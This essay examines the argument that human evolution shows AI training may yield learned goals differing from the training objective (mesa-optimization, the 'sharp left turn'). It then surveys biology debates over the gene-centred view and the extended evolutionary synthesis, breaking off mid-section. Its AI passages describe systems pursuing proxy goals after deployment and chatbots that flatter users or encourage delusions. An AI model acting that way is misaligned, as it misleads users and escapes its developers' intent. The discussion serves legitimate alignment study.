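# Niche construction, extended evolutionary theory and the analogy between human evolution and AI training

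## What is the argument from human evolution about the goals of AI systems?

The evolution analogy is an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its proponents point out that natural selection shaped human beings to spread their genes, yet people pursue food, friendship, music and much else, and few think about spreading their genes. Developers shape AI systems in a similar way, by repeatedly favouring whatever behaviour scores well. The proponents conclude that a developer who trains a system toward one goal should expect it to end up pursuing a different one.

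This argument assumes an account of evolution that some biologists think is too simple. Organisms change the environments in which they evolve, selection may act on groups as well as on individuals, and parents pass on more than DNA. Whether any of this matters for AI depends on which claims about evolution the argument uses.

### The terms

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters than squirrels without it, so the instinct spread. Fitness is success at reproducing, so a squirrel that leaves four surviving young has twice the fitness of one that leaves two. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) starts with species in which some members never reproduce, which this definition handles poorly. A sterile worker ant can still spread her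 genes by raising sisters who carry many of the same ones. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to relatives.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers its error. For example, if a network gives "Paris" too low a probability after "the capital of France is", gradient descent shifts each weight slightly to raise that probability. The training objective is the quantity that gradient descent improves, which may be a loss or a reward. In this example, it is the probability of the correct next word.

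A learned goal is an outcome that a trained system's behaviour steers towards, and it may differ from the training objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with a maze in which a system receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so a system that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn identical scores. Their behaviour differs only after distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. If the doors are now blue and some other objects are red, the first system still reaches a door, but the second navigates just as capably to a red object instead.

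### The premises

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of modern humans for inclusive fitness.
2. The brains that resulted pursue other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, which went along with inclusive fitness in the ancestral environment.
3. When human abilities and surroundings changed, those things came apart from inclusive fitness, and people kept pursuing them anyway.
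4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it alters a system according to how well its behaviour scores, and does not write a goal into it directly.
5. AI systems will meet conditions in use that differ from those in training, partly because more capable systems have more options.
6. Therefore AI systems will probably acquire learned goals that differ from the training objective, and will pursue them after deployment.

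The second premise is the easiest to support. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that sperm and egg banks gave people an easy way to have hundreds of offspring, yet hardly anybody queued up. They also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay one dollar for a stranger with superhuman powers to arrange for a million children to each carry one of their chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent declined, and at a price of $10,000 only 30 percent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the better figure is around 43,000, which makes the refusals even more surprising. They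 warn against taking the poll seriously, because the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may just have distrusted the stranger. Even so, anyone who cared only about inclusive fitness would have accepted without hesitation.

The fourth premise carries the whole argument across from biology to machines, and it is where most of the disagreement lies.

### From illustration to evidence

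The idea is older than modern AI systems. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his earlier writing, Yudkowsky asked why evolution had not produced agents that care only about inclusive fitness and eat only because they have reasoned that eating helps them reproduce. Part of his answer was that such a powerful reasoner is hard to build.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced technical terms for the idea in 2019. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. They call gradient descent the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The network's objective is the mesa-objective. In their biological example,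 natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Most organisms, including plants, are not mesa-optimizers, because they only carry out responses that selection has already tuned.

Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose the environment comes in N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy, and training has a budget P of optimisation power, measured in bits. It spends f(x) of that budget on finding a system that can do x bits of searching for itself, and spreads the remainder over the N situations. The total power brought to bear on each situation is then

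(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The system's own search counts in full because it runs anew in each situation, while the tuning done in advance is divided by N. Training should settle on the x that makes the sum largest. For a smooth f, this happens where f′(x) = N, so if each further bit of search ability takes more optimization to find than the last, a more varied world, with its larger N, favors more search ability. This is a toy model, as its makers admit, but it explains why they expect goal-directed search in systems that have to cope with the real world and not in systems that play tic-tac-toe.

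In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats human evolution as evidence. He describes inclusive fitness as an "outer loss function" and argues that even hard training on an exact loss function does not put a representation of that function inside the system. Humans, he writes, are "the only case we know about". On his account, human behaviour still tracked fitness when farming began, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion, and stopped doing so only later, when new technology, including contraception, arrived too fast for natural selection to follow.

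Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the same outcome again that does not depend on the human case. An organism or network with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and does worse, so selection or gradient descent tends to correct those beliefs. Neither process corrects a goal that agrees with the training objective in every training case but differs from it elsewhere. Abilities should therefore carry over to new conditions better than alignment, the match between a system's goals and the intended ones.

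Soares developed this point the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*, which Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, describes as an elaboration of something already in Yudkowsky's list. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a stage at which AI systems begin to work well in domains far beyond their training while their good behaviour fails to carry over. He writes that apes ate because they were hungry, and could not have eaten for the sake of inclusive fitness because they could not reason about it. Their descendants can, and they still eat because they are hungry. Clever people want more accurate beliefs, but they show no interest in replacing their enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about genes. Soares explains this asymmetry with the image of a well that systems slide into. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because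 a common logical structure lies behind them, but that structure does not determine what goals the thinking serves.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a critique, treats the comparison with natural selection as the book's primary argument that alignment by gradient descent will fail. The best-known example is about food. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, which in prehistory meant energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy.

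An online supplement to that chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains the mechanism. Human ancestors had to eat long before any of them could understand nutrition. Genes could more easily connect the taste of sugar to existing reward circuits than connect those circuits to a concept no brain yet held. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent takes similar shortcuts, reinforcing whatever most readily improves the score. They give flattery as a present-day example, saying that AI developers wanted systems that help people but got systems with something like an urge to please people.

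In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares also argued that developers can learn only so much about an AI system's goals by watching its behaviour. Suppose one theory holds that early humans cared about reproduction itself, and another that they cared about things that happened to lead to it, and would invent birth control once they could. Both theories predict that early humans will reproduce well, and better as they grow cleverer, so watching them reproduce cannot settle which is right. Similarly, an AI system's helpful behaviour in familiar conditions is consistent with its having either the intended goal or a neighbouring one. This seems correct, and it removes one ground for confidence, but it gives no reason to think the neighbouring goal more likely. For that, Soares relies on theory, the human case, and odd failures in current systems,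 such as chatbots that encourage users' delusions.

### Two versions of different strength

So how much can the human case bear? The argument comes in two versions, and people often slide from one to the other.

In the weak version of the argument, human evolution shows that selecting for X need not produce a mind that pursues X in new conditions. One example is enough to establish this, if human evolution really is one, and almost everybody in the debate accepts the conclusion. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist says he has refuted the idea that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. The optimist agrees that the idea was dumb, but argues that designers can learn which training setups produce which goals and choose accordingly.

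In the strong version of the argument, evolution's record shows that training leads to a *large* departure from its objective by default. The sharp left turn needs something like this. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, another post by Soares, separates the two versions more carefully than most. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He also claims that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way people value inclusive fitness, but he calls this a stronger claim with more room for argument.

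Some defenders reply that they need only the weak version. They argue that abstract motives such as curiosity and compassion leave a person to work out what to do, whereas a reflex like blinking more or less specifies the behaviour. In the twentieth century people eradicated smallpox out of motives their prehistoric ancestors would have recognised, using methods and institutions that natural selection had never acted on. If old motives can suddenly produce such new behaviour, a system's conduct in training gives little guide to its conduct later, whether or not evolution ever had a single objective.

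Critics accept these facts but draw a different conclusion. A prehistoric person who heard about modern doctors would have welcomed them. People kept their motives when they entered the modern world and changed only how they pursued them. If AI systems likewise kept the motives they acquired in training when conditions changed, humans might be quite content with the result.

Critics of the argument compare modern people with their ancestors and find them much alike, while defenders measure modern people against the standard of inclusive fitness and find a wide gap. The critics' comparison applies to AI if a developer's intentions correspond to the motives that natural selection produced in humans, and the defenders' applies if they correspond to inclusive fitness, the criterion by which selection produced those motives. The human example alone is not enough to decide which correspondence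 holds.

The argument also rests on a single case. A commenter under Soares's post observed, seemingly correctly, that any method that succeeds in aligning AI will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so the human example cannot distinguish methods that would work from those that would not. Soares grants that developers, who can foresee trouble and change their procedures, have a better chance than natural selection had, but he doubts that current proposals use this advantage.

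### What corresponds to what

Spelling out the pairing shows how much the argument leaves to the reader.

| Part | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Natural selection | Gradient descent on a training objective |
| Thing selected | Gene variants, by way of the bodies and brains they help to build | The network's weights |
| Environment | The surroundings of ancestral humans | Training data, tasks and feedback |
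| Inheritance | DNA, from parent to child | Weights, from one update to the next |
| Result | A brain with goals of its own | A trained network, perhaps with learned goals |

Even the selector, in the first row, is unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues assign that role to gradient descent, while Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the humans who develop AI play the part of natural selection. The choice matters because developers, unlike an algorithm, have some foresight.

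The rows on selection and inheritance leave out a difference that both sides acknowledge. Natural selection shapes a brain indirectly, by changing the genome that builds it, whereas gradient descent changes every weight in the network directly. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and contrast it with the billions or trillions of values that gradient descent adjusts on every batch of text. Optimists have taken this as a reason for hope, since it lets a developer specify far more. Yudkowsky had dismissed that reply before they made it, in the list that MIRI published. In the supplement, he and Soares treat the difference as a reason for worry. They argue that because the genome has so little room, making people who really were friendly was a compact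 way to make people who looked friendly, and that gradient descent is under less pressure to find compact solutions.

The table's account of human evolution also contains four assumptions that later biological theory has called into question.

The argument treats the environment as fixed. Hubinger and colleagues write of selection for inclusive fitness "in some environment", and Yudkowsky of an "ancestral training environment" that stayed the same until technology changed it. Yudkowsky and Soares do ask how an AI system will act as it increasingly changes the world around it, but only for the period after training. The argument leaves out the fact that human ancestors were altering the selection pressures on themselves all along.

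The argument assumes that selection acts at only one level, that of individuals competing to spread their genes. Inclusive fitness takes into account the help they give to relatives, but the argument leaves out competition between groups.

The argument treats genes as the only inheritance. To show that people disregard evolution's objective, Hubinger and colleagues ask whether people care how common their gene variants are. Yudkowsky mentions cultural evolution, but as one of the things that broke the link with fitness late in human evolution, not as a second channel through which selection had been working for much longer.

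Another premise of the argument is that selection maximises one quantity. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* refers to the "single, unified objective" for which our ancestors were trained, though it concedes in a footnote on the same page that natural selection is not particularly simple or unified. Some critics of the analogy go further, arguing that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never a target in the way a training objective is.

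## What is the gene-centred view, and what do its critics want to change?

Two of those assumptions, about genes and about the level at which selection acts, are simplified forms of the gene-centred view. On this view, adaptations are best explained by asking which gene variants left more copies than their rivals. George Williams, William Hamilton and Richard Dawkins developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and it still shapes how many people learn about evolution. Some critics say it mistakes the record of selection for the cause. Others want a broader theory, the extended evolutionary synthesis, and have argued with more conventional biologists for over a decade, often bad-temperedly.

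### Replicators and vehicles

In the early 1960s biologists often explained an animal's behaviour by its benefit to the species. If a bird laid fewer eggs than it could, some supposed it was keeping the population from outgrowing its food. Williams, an American biologist, attacked this habit in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that small advantages can accumulate only in something that lasts for many generations. Bodies don't last that long, and neither do whole sets of genes, because sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes each generation. For example, some of Socrates's genes may still be around, even though his combination of them died with him.

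Dawkins brought the gene-centred view to a wide public in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and later settled on two terms for it. A replicator is anything that passes its structure on to copies of itself, and genes are the main example. A vehicle, usually a body, is something replicators help to build, and its success determines how many copies they leave. Suppose a gene variant gives hawks sharper eyesight. Hawks that carry it catch more prey and raise more chicks. Each hawk dies, but the variant survives in its chicks and becomes common over the centuries.

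The word "selfish" is a metaphor, since genes have no desires. The genes that exist today are those whose effects got them copied. The gene-centred view also does not imply that genes alone fix an organism's traits. A gene "for" sharp eyesight in hawks is one whose carriers see better, on average, than hawks without it, in the conditions where hawks grow up.

Much of the view's standing comes from its success with a problem that had troubled Darwin, which is why animals help each other at a cost to themselves. In 1964 Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives will spread when

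rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and r is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene variant. For full siblings, r is 1/2. Suppose a jay gives up one chick of her own to help her full sister, who then raises three more than she would have alone. Then rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so the tendency spreads.

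Counting copies shows why this works. If the tendency comes from a single rare variant, the chick that the helper gave up had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so helping loses half a copy on average. Her sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the variant, and if she does, each of her chicks has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. Three extra chicks therefore add three-quarters of a copy on average, and the variant becomes more common. If the two birds were only half-sisters, the gain would fall to three-eighths of a copy, less than the half lost, and a variant that led to such help would become rarer.

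In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins extended this reasoning to the effects genes have outside the organism's body. An organism's phenotype is the set of its observable traits, such as eye colour or running speed. A gene variant that leads beavers to build better dams gives them a larger lake and safer access to food, and it spreads for the same reason as a variant for sharper teeth. The lake is therefore part of the extended phenotype of beaver genes. A parasite's genes can also affect the body of its host, and Dawkins suggested that some flukes make the snails they live in grow thicker shells. He counted an effect as part of the extended phenotype only if differences in it change how well the gene variants behind it replicate. The footprints beavers leave in mud do not count, because their shape does not affect how well any variant replicates.

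So the gene-centred view includes what animals build. It treats a beaver's dam as an effect of genes, and the later critics wanted, among other things, to treat the dam as a cause of evolution as well.

### The bookkeeping objection

In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that gene fitnesses are a kind of bookkeeping. They accepted that anyone can calculate how well a gene variant does on average, but denied that the average explains anything.

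Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. People carry two copies of a gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Here, A is the common variant and S is the sickle variant. In regions with malaria, people with two copies of A (AA) are vulnerable to it. People with one of each (AS) have considerable protection and are mostly healthy, while people with two copies of S (SS) have severe anaemia. Suppose the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

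To get the fitness of a variant, average over the partners it is likely to have. If people mate at random and S makes up a fraction q of all copies, then

fitness of S = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.2

fitness of A = (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 1.

When S makes up 1 percent of the copies, nearly every S sits beside an A. S then averages 0.992 against 0.901 for A, so it spreads. At 30 percent, S sits beside another S far more often and averages 0.76 against 0.93 for A, so it declines. The averages are equal when S makes up one-ninth of the copies, about 11 percent, and the population settles there.

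The biology of S, the mosquitoes and the patients is the same in the 1 percent and 30 percent cases, so AA, AS and SS have the same fitnesses in both. The average fitness of S differs only because the makeup of the population does. Sober and Lewontin concluded that in cases like this selection acts on people with particular *pairs* of variants, and the fitness of S merely reflects the outcome. S has no consistent effect, because it improves a person's chances when paired with A and sharply reduces them when paired with another S.

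Sober and Lewontin thought some genes were exceptions to this. For example, male house mice with one copy of a variant called t can pass it to 90 percent or more of their offspring, instead of the usual half, because t impairs the sperm that lack it. The variant spreads through its own effect, even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

Defenders of the gene-centred view had a good reply. Dawkins had already compared genes to rowers, each of whom succeeds by doing well in the company of the others. In 1988 the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher worked the reply out in detail, proposing to treat the partner variant as part of the environment. S has a fitness of 1 beside A and 0.2 beside another S, whatever the frequencies are. The frequencies only determine how often S is in each environment. The fitness of a whole person also depends on circumstances. Without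 malaria, the fitness of people with AA would rise from 0.9 to about 1. If depending on context disqualified S as a cause, it would disqualify people with AA as well.

This reply seems to show that a gene-level description can carry as much information as a description of people. It doesn't show that the gene-level description is the only correct one, and Sterelny and Kitcher, who favoured having several, did not say that it was. Both descriptions predict the same frequencies in every generation, so biologists could not use an experiment to choose between them. But the objection does show that selection need not have acted on gene variants one at a time, even though biologists can record any genetic evolution as a change in the variants' frequencies.

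The gene-centred view has largely survived these criticisms. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, reviewed its record in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, a University of Bergen lecture marking the fiftieth anniversary of Dawkins's book, and argued that many of the view's key insights still stand.

### The extended evolutionary synthesis

The other critics have a broader target, the modern synthesis. Biologists developed it in the 1930s and 1940s by combining Darwin's theory with genetics, and it describes evolution as change in the frequencies of gene variants in a population. It differs from the gene-centred view, though people often confuse the two. Ernst Mayr, one of the architects of the modern synthesis, insisted that selection acts on whole organisms.

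In October 2014 *Nature* published a debate titled *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* Kevin Laland (now Lala), a biologist at St Andrews, and seven colleagues answered "Yes, urgently". One of them was Sterelny, so a person can evidently defend the gene's-eye view and still think evolutionary theory needs extending. Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and five colleagues answered "No, all is well".

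Laland and colleagues describe the standard theory as a simple story in which new variation comes from random mutation, inheritance occurs through DNA, and natural selection is the only cause of adaptation. They think it neglects four things.

Developmental bias is the tendency of growing organisms to produce some forms more readily than others. In one group of over a thousand centipede species, for example, all have an odd number of segments with legs because of the way their segments develop. Plasticity is an organism's capacity to develop differently in different conditions. Commodore butterflies, for instance, emerge in one colour in the dry season and another in the wet. Niche construction occurs when organisms change their surroundings in ways that alter the selection acting on them or their descendants. Non-genetic inheritance is resemblance between generations carried by something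 other than DNA sequence, such as chemical marks on DNA or habits that young animals learn.

The extended evolutionary synthesis (EES) is a proposed framework that counts these processes among the causes that direct evolution. In *More on how and why*, a 2013 reply to critics, its advocates admitted that the various reformers still resembled "a disorganized protest movement" and had no clear statement of their assumptions. Laland and several colleagues published a full statement in 2015. In *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, the philosopher of science Tim Lewens quotes their description of it as "a distinctively different framework for understanding evolution", in which development, along with selection, is partly responsible for the direction and pace of evolution.

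The framework rests on two ideas. One is constructive development, the idea that an organism's genes, cells and surroundings influence one another as it grows, so it does not simply carry out a program written in its genes. The other is reciprocal causation, the idea that organisms are both causes and products of the selection they undergo. Laland and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting termites with volcanoes. An eruption changes the conditions of life in ways unrelated to the organisms nearby. Termites build and regulate their mounds in a consistent way that past selection has shaped, and the mounds then affect which termites do well. Laland and colleagues complain that standard theory treats eruptions and mounds alike, simply as environments to which organisms adapt.

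The EES also makes predictions. All but one of those in the table come from the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis project's *How the EES differs from the Modern Synthesis*. The other comes from the project's final report, Extended Evolutionary Synthesis (2022).

| Subject | Standard expectation, as the project describes it | EES prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Genes change first, then traits | Traits can change first, and genes follow |
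| New variants | Random in direction, and usually neutral or slightly harmful | Often directional and functional |
| Where new variants appear | In a single individual, by mutation | Often in many individuals at once, in response to the environment |
| The same trait evolving in separate populations | Similar selection in each | Similar selection, developmental bias, niche construction or a mixture |
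| Surroundings that organisms alter | Not systematically different from surroundings that change for other reasons | Tend to change in ways that suit the organisms or their descendants |
| Stability and productivity of ecosystems | Competition and feeding relations | Depend critically on niche construction and on the altered surroundings that generations leave behind |

Some of these predictions contain a "can" or a "may", so a few clear cases would satisfy them, and few biologists would deny that such cases exist. The prediction about surroundings is easier to disprove, because it would be false if animals turned out to spoil their surroundings about as often as they improve them.

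The project's final report lists more than 200 publications from a research programme that the John Templeton Foundation supported with $7.5 million. As Lewens points out, this record shows that the ideas are fruitful, but not that the basic structure of evolutionary theory has to change, because other approaches might have led to the same discoveries.

### "No, all is well"

Wray and Hoekstra reply that niche construction is a new name for something biologists have studied for well over a century. They cite Darwin's last book, published in 1881, which described how earthworms adapt to soil that they themselves modify. They make much the same argument about the other three processes, all of which they study themselves, and call Laland's picture of the standard theory "a caricature that views the field as static and monolithic".

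Wray and Hoekstra also question some of the evidence. Laland and colleagues think that traits often change before genes do. Sticklebacks and Arctic char, for instance, grow different bodies depending on whether they live and feed at the bottom or in open water, and the two forms seem to be on the way to becoming separate species. Conventional biologists agree that a trait that begins as a response to the environment can later become genetically fixed, which Conrad Waddington called genetic assimilation more than half a century ago. But Wray and Hoekstra reply that few cases are known outside the laboratory, and that nobody can yet tell whether the process is rare or few people have looked for it. They also know of no new trait that depends on epigenetic marks alone, without any difference in gene sequence.

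A similar disagreement concerns the cichlid fish of Lake Malawi and Lake Tanganyika. The fish in each lake are more closely related to one another than to those in the other lake, yet both lakes contain species with fleshy lips, species with bulging foreheads and species with short, robust jaws. Laland and colleagues say that explaining this by selection on random variation "requires extraordinary coincidence", and they suggest that development steered both groups towards the same forms. This seems too quick, because fish that feed in similar ways face similar selection on their jaws without any coincidence. Developmental bias may still have helped, but we can't tell how much from the resemblance alone.

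Wray, Hoekstra and their colleagues hold that the basic processes of evolution are selection, mutation, recombination, gene flow between populations and drift, which is random change in gene frequencies. They call Laland's four processes "add-ons" that can alter the results but that evolution could do without. They also ask why these four deserve special treatment, since other biologists could make an equal case for extinction or for interactions between genes.

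The two sides agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both accept that organisms often respond usefully to new conditions, that development makes some variants more common than others, that animals alter the selection they face, and that some resemblance between parents and offspring does not come from DNA. Both also keep natural selection at the centre. The project's introduction on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis site presents the EES as something to use alongside traditional thinking, not as a replacement. The open factual questions are how often traits change first and genetic change follows, how far developmental bias has steered adaptation, and how widespread and durable non-genetic inheritance is.

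### Why more evidence has not ended the quarrel

Lewens calls the reformers "radicals" and their opponents "accretionists", because the opponents expect the theory to grow by addition. He finds that the two sides disagree about history and philosophy as well as facts, so more data alone wouldn't settle the dispute.

The historical question is what the standard theory *is*. If it is a set of assumptions from the 1930s and 1940s, such as that inheritance runs through genes, then good evidence of other inheritance counts against it. If it is a growing collection of tools, biologists may be able to use those tools to analyse the same evidence. A biologist can also accept one of the radicals' main factual claims and reject their programme. Russell Bonduriansky and Troy Day argue in a book that non-genetic inheritance matters a great deal in evolution, but they analyse it with the Price equation,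 a general formula for evolutionary change that biologists have used since the 1970s, and they are sceptical of the EES.

The philosophical disagreement is sharpest over adaptation. In a 2017 paper that Lewens quotes, Brian Charlesworth and colleagues call selection on gene variants "the only credible process underlying the evolution of adaptive organismal traits". Laland and colleagues had written in 2015 that the generation of adaptation "does not rest on selection alone". Lewens shows that these claims need not contradict each other, because they may answer different questions. Selection is a good explanation of why the peppered moths in some Derbyshire woods are dark and not pale. Part of the reason peppered moths evolved camouflage at all, and not a way of squirting noxious chemicals at birds, is probably that moth development makes a change of colour much easier to reach. This second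 explanation does not reduce the role of selection.

The radicals also make the stronger claim that some adaptations were not themselves selected for. Learning is the clearest case. An animal may discover by trial and error how to escape a predator its species has never met, and its young may copy it. Past selection explains why the animal can learn, but not why it has this particular skill. Lewens thinks the accretionists are willing to concede this point about learning. The two sides still disagree about whether growth and development include many other processes that search for solutions in the same way.

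Work by Richard Watson and his collaborators is hard to assign to one camp. They argue that "gene networks evolve like neural networks learn". A neural network trained on many examples can often handle a new one, because it has picked up what the examples have in common. In the same way, they say, a lineage that has evolved through many related environments may come to produce variants that suit a new one. The mechanism is ordinary mutation and selection, as an accretionist would want, but it lets selection prepare a lineage for new conditions. Biologists had generally thought this impossible, and it is closer to what the radicals have been saying.

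The two camps also disagree about whether niche construction is itself an evolutionary "process". Thomas Scott-Phillips and colleagues say it isn't, because it only creates the conditions on which selection acts. Lewens replies by citing runaway sexual selection, in which a female preference for long tails and the long tails reinforce each other over generations. Runaway selection is also a form of natural selection, but biologists still call it a process because models of it explain traits that would otherwise be puzzling. He would call niche construction a process if models of it did the same. This seems sensible because it replaces an argument about a word with a question that research can answer.

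But he also warns the radicals against picturing selection as a force that the environment exerts on organisms, with niche construction as a second force pushing back. Selection consists of differences in expected reproduction, which always come from organisms and environments acting on each other. The philosophical paper *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation* goes further, arguing that if selection is an emergent process, over and above the events in individual lives, it cannot take part in cycles of reciprocal causation at all. Even if this is right, beavers still change the selection on beavers, and the EES would just need to describe it differently.

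### The dispute since 2024

Lala, Uller and colleagues (2024) have since made the radicals' case at book length in *Evolution Evolving*. They argue that biologists need to study development to explain adaptation and biodiversity well, and say that this does not undermine the importance of natural selection. In the University of St Andrews' announcement of the book, *Ever evolving evolution*, the Harvard biologist Marc Kirschner calls it "a tour de force". Such endorsements are weak evidence, and Kirschner is hardly a neutral judge, since he helped develop one of the ideas about variation that the radicals rely on.

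Eva Jablonka's favourable review of the book in *Nature* in January 2025 reopened the old argument. The blog Sandwalk (2025) complained that the journal had again chosen a friendly reviewer. Later that year the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne attacked the review in *Nature screws up again* (2025), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, and printed a letter from Charlesworth and three others that *Nature* had rejected. They object that Jablonka had written an earlier article supporting the EES with two of the book's authors. In fact, three of them, Lala, Tobias Uller and Marcus Feldman, signed the 2014 essay with her.

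Little of this dispute is about the facts, as one example in the review shows. Sheep, pigs, horses, dogs and foxes bred for tameness also tend to have smaller brains and teeth, curly tails and white patches. Jablonka traces all these traits to one type of cell in the embryo, the neural crest cell. She argues that the pattern is hard to understand if mutations arise at random, but easy once biologists look at development.

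Coyne accepts that the pattern exists but rejects the lesson drawn from it. He says genes often have several effects, so breeders who select for tameness also select for the other effects of the same genes. When biologists call mutations "random", they mean that mutations occur regardless of whether they help the organism. They have never meant that every change is equally likely. Charlesworth borrowed an illustration from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who said that selection could produce people with Shakespeare's intellect and a heavyweight boxer's physique, but could not produce a race of angels until mutations arose for the wings and the moral qualities.

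Coyne is right about the word, and the table of predictions has the same weakness, because its "standard expectation" about random variants is not what most of the radicals' opponents believe. But he doesn't really address the radicals' answer. Laland and colleagues had already complained in 2014 that biologists usually mention developmental bias only as a constraint, to explain why some adaptation didn't appear. They want biologists to use it to explain the forms that did appear as well. This is a difference of emphasis, but it can affect which experiments people think of doing.

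Coyne and Charlesworth treat the EES as the work of a noisy minority, but not every outsider has been so dismissive. In *Development developing*, Lewens (2025) calls the book excellent and finds its case for studying development compelling. He criticises its account of how development produces new adaptations and its picture of how development and selection affect each other, the points where the philosophical disagreement was already deepest. In February 2026, the historical review *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* still treated it as a central question whether the evidence justifies speaking of a new paradigm.

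Whether the reformers are succeeding depends on their goal. Müller (2017), in *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary*, wanted a theory with a different "core logic", and the field as a whole shows little sign of having adopted one. Lewens had suggested a more modest kind of success, in which a community of researchers works under the EES name and produces results that other biologists value. He thought this was already happening.

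## Did evolution have an objective in the way that AI training does?

Both sides of that dispute keep natural selection at the centre of evolution. The evolution analogy goes further and treats inclusive fitness as the counterpart of a training objective. Developers specify a training objective and a computer calculates it at every step, but nobody specified inclusive fitness and nothing in nature calculates it. If natural selection wasn't maximising anything, it is unclear what humans are supposed to have departed from. This matters most for the strong version of the analogy, which needs a measure of how large the departure was.

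### What natural selection increases

Suppose a breeder keeps 100 moths and prefers pale ones. Their colour depends on one gene with a light variant and a dark variant, and 60% of the copies are light. With random mating, 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third breed, which leaves 36, 36 and 8 moths. Each of these passes on 100 gametes (sperm or egg cells), and each gamete carries one copy of the gene.

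The light variant starts with 120 copies and passes on 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark variant starts with 80 copies and passes on 2,600, so its fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 120/200 = 0.6 to 5,400/8,000 = 0.675.

Average fitness rises too. The average moth, including those that didn't breed, passed on 80 gametes. If the breeder applies the same rules to the next generation, the average will be 83.75, because more of the moths are pale.

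In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a general reason for such gains, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness because of the gene variants they carry. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, derives it from the Price equation. Let g be the heritable part of some trait, and w an individual's fitness relative to the population average. Then

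change in average g due to selection = cov(w, g) = β × var(g).

The covariance, cov(w, g), is large when individuals with a high g also tend to have a high w. The slope of the best straight line for predicting w from g is β. If the trait is fitness itself, the slope is 1 and the change is var(g). A variance is never negative, so neither is the change due to selection. For the moths, each light copy adds 25 gametes to a moth's average output. This makes the genetic variance 300, and dividing it by the average of 80 gives the gain of 3.75.

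Natural selection doesn't always look like a process with an objective, because average fitness can fall while it is at work, even if the climate never changes. In a textbook example, some fruit-bearing bushes evolve trunks and become trees. The trees spread because they take light and water from the remaining bushes, which weaken and die. But trunks take a lot of resources to grow, and once nearly every plant is a tree, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes once did. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the advantage of a trait depends on how common it is.

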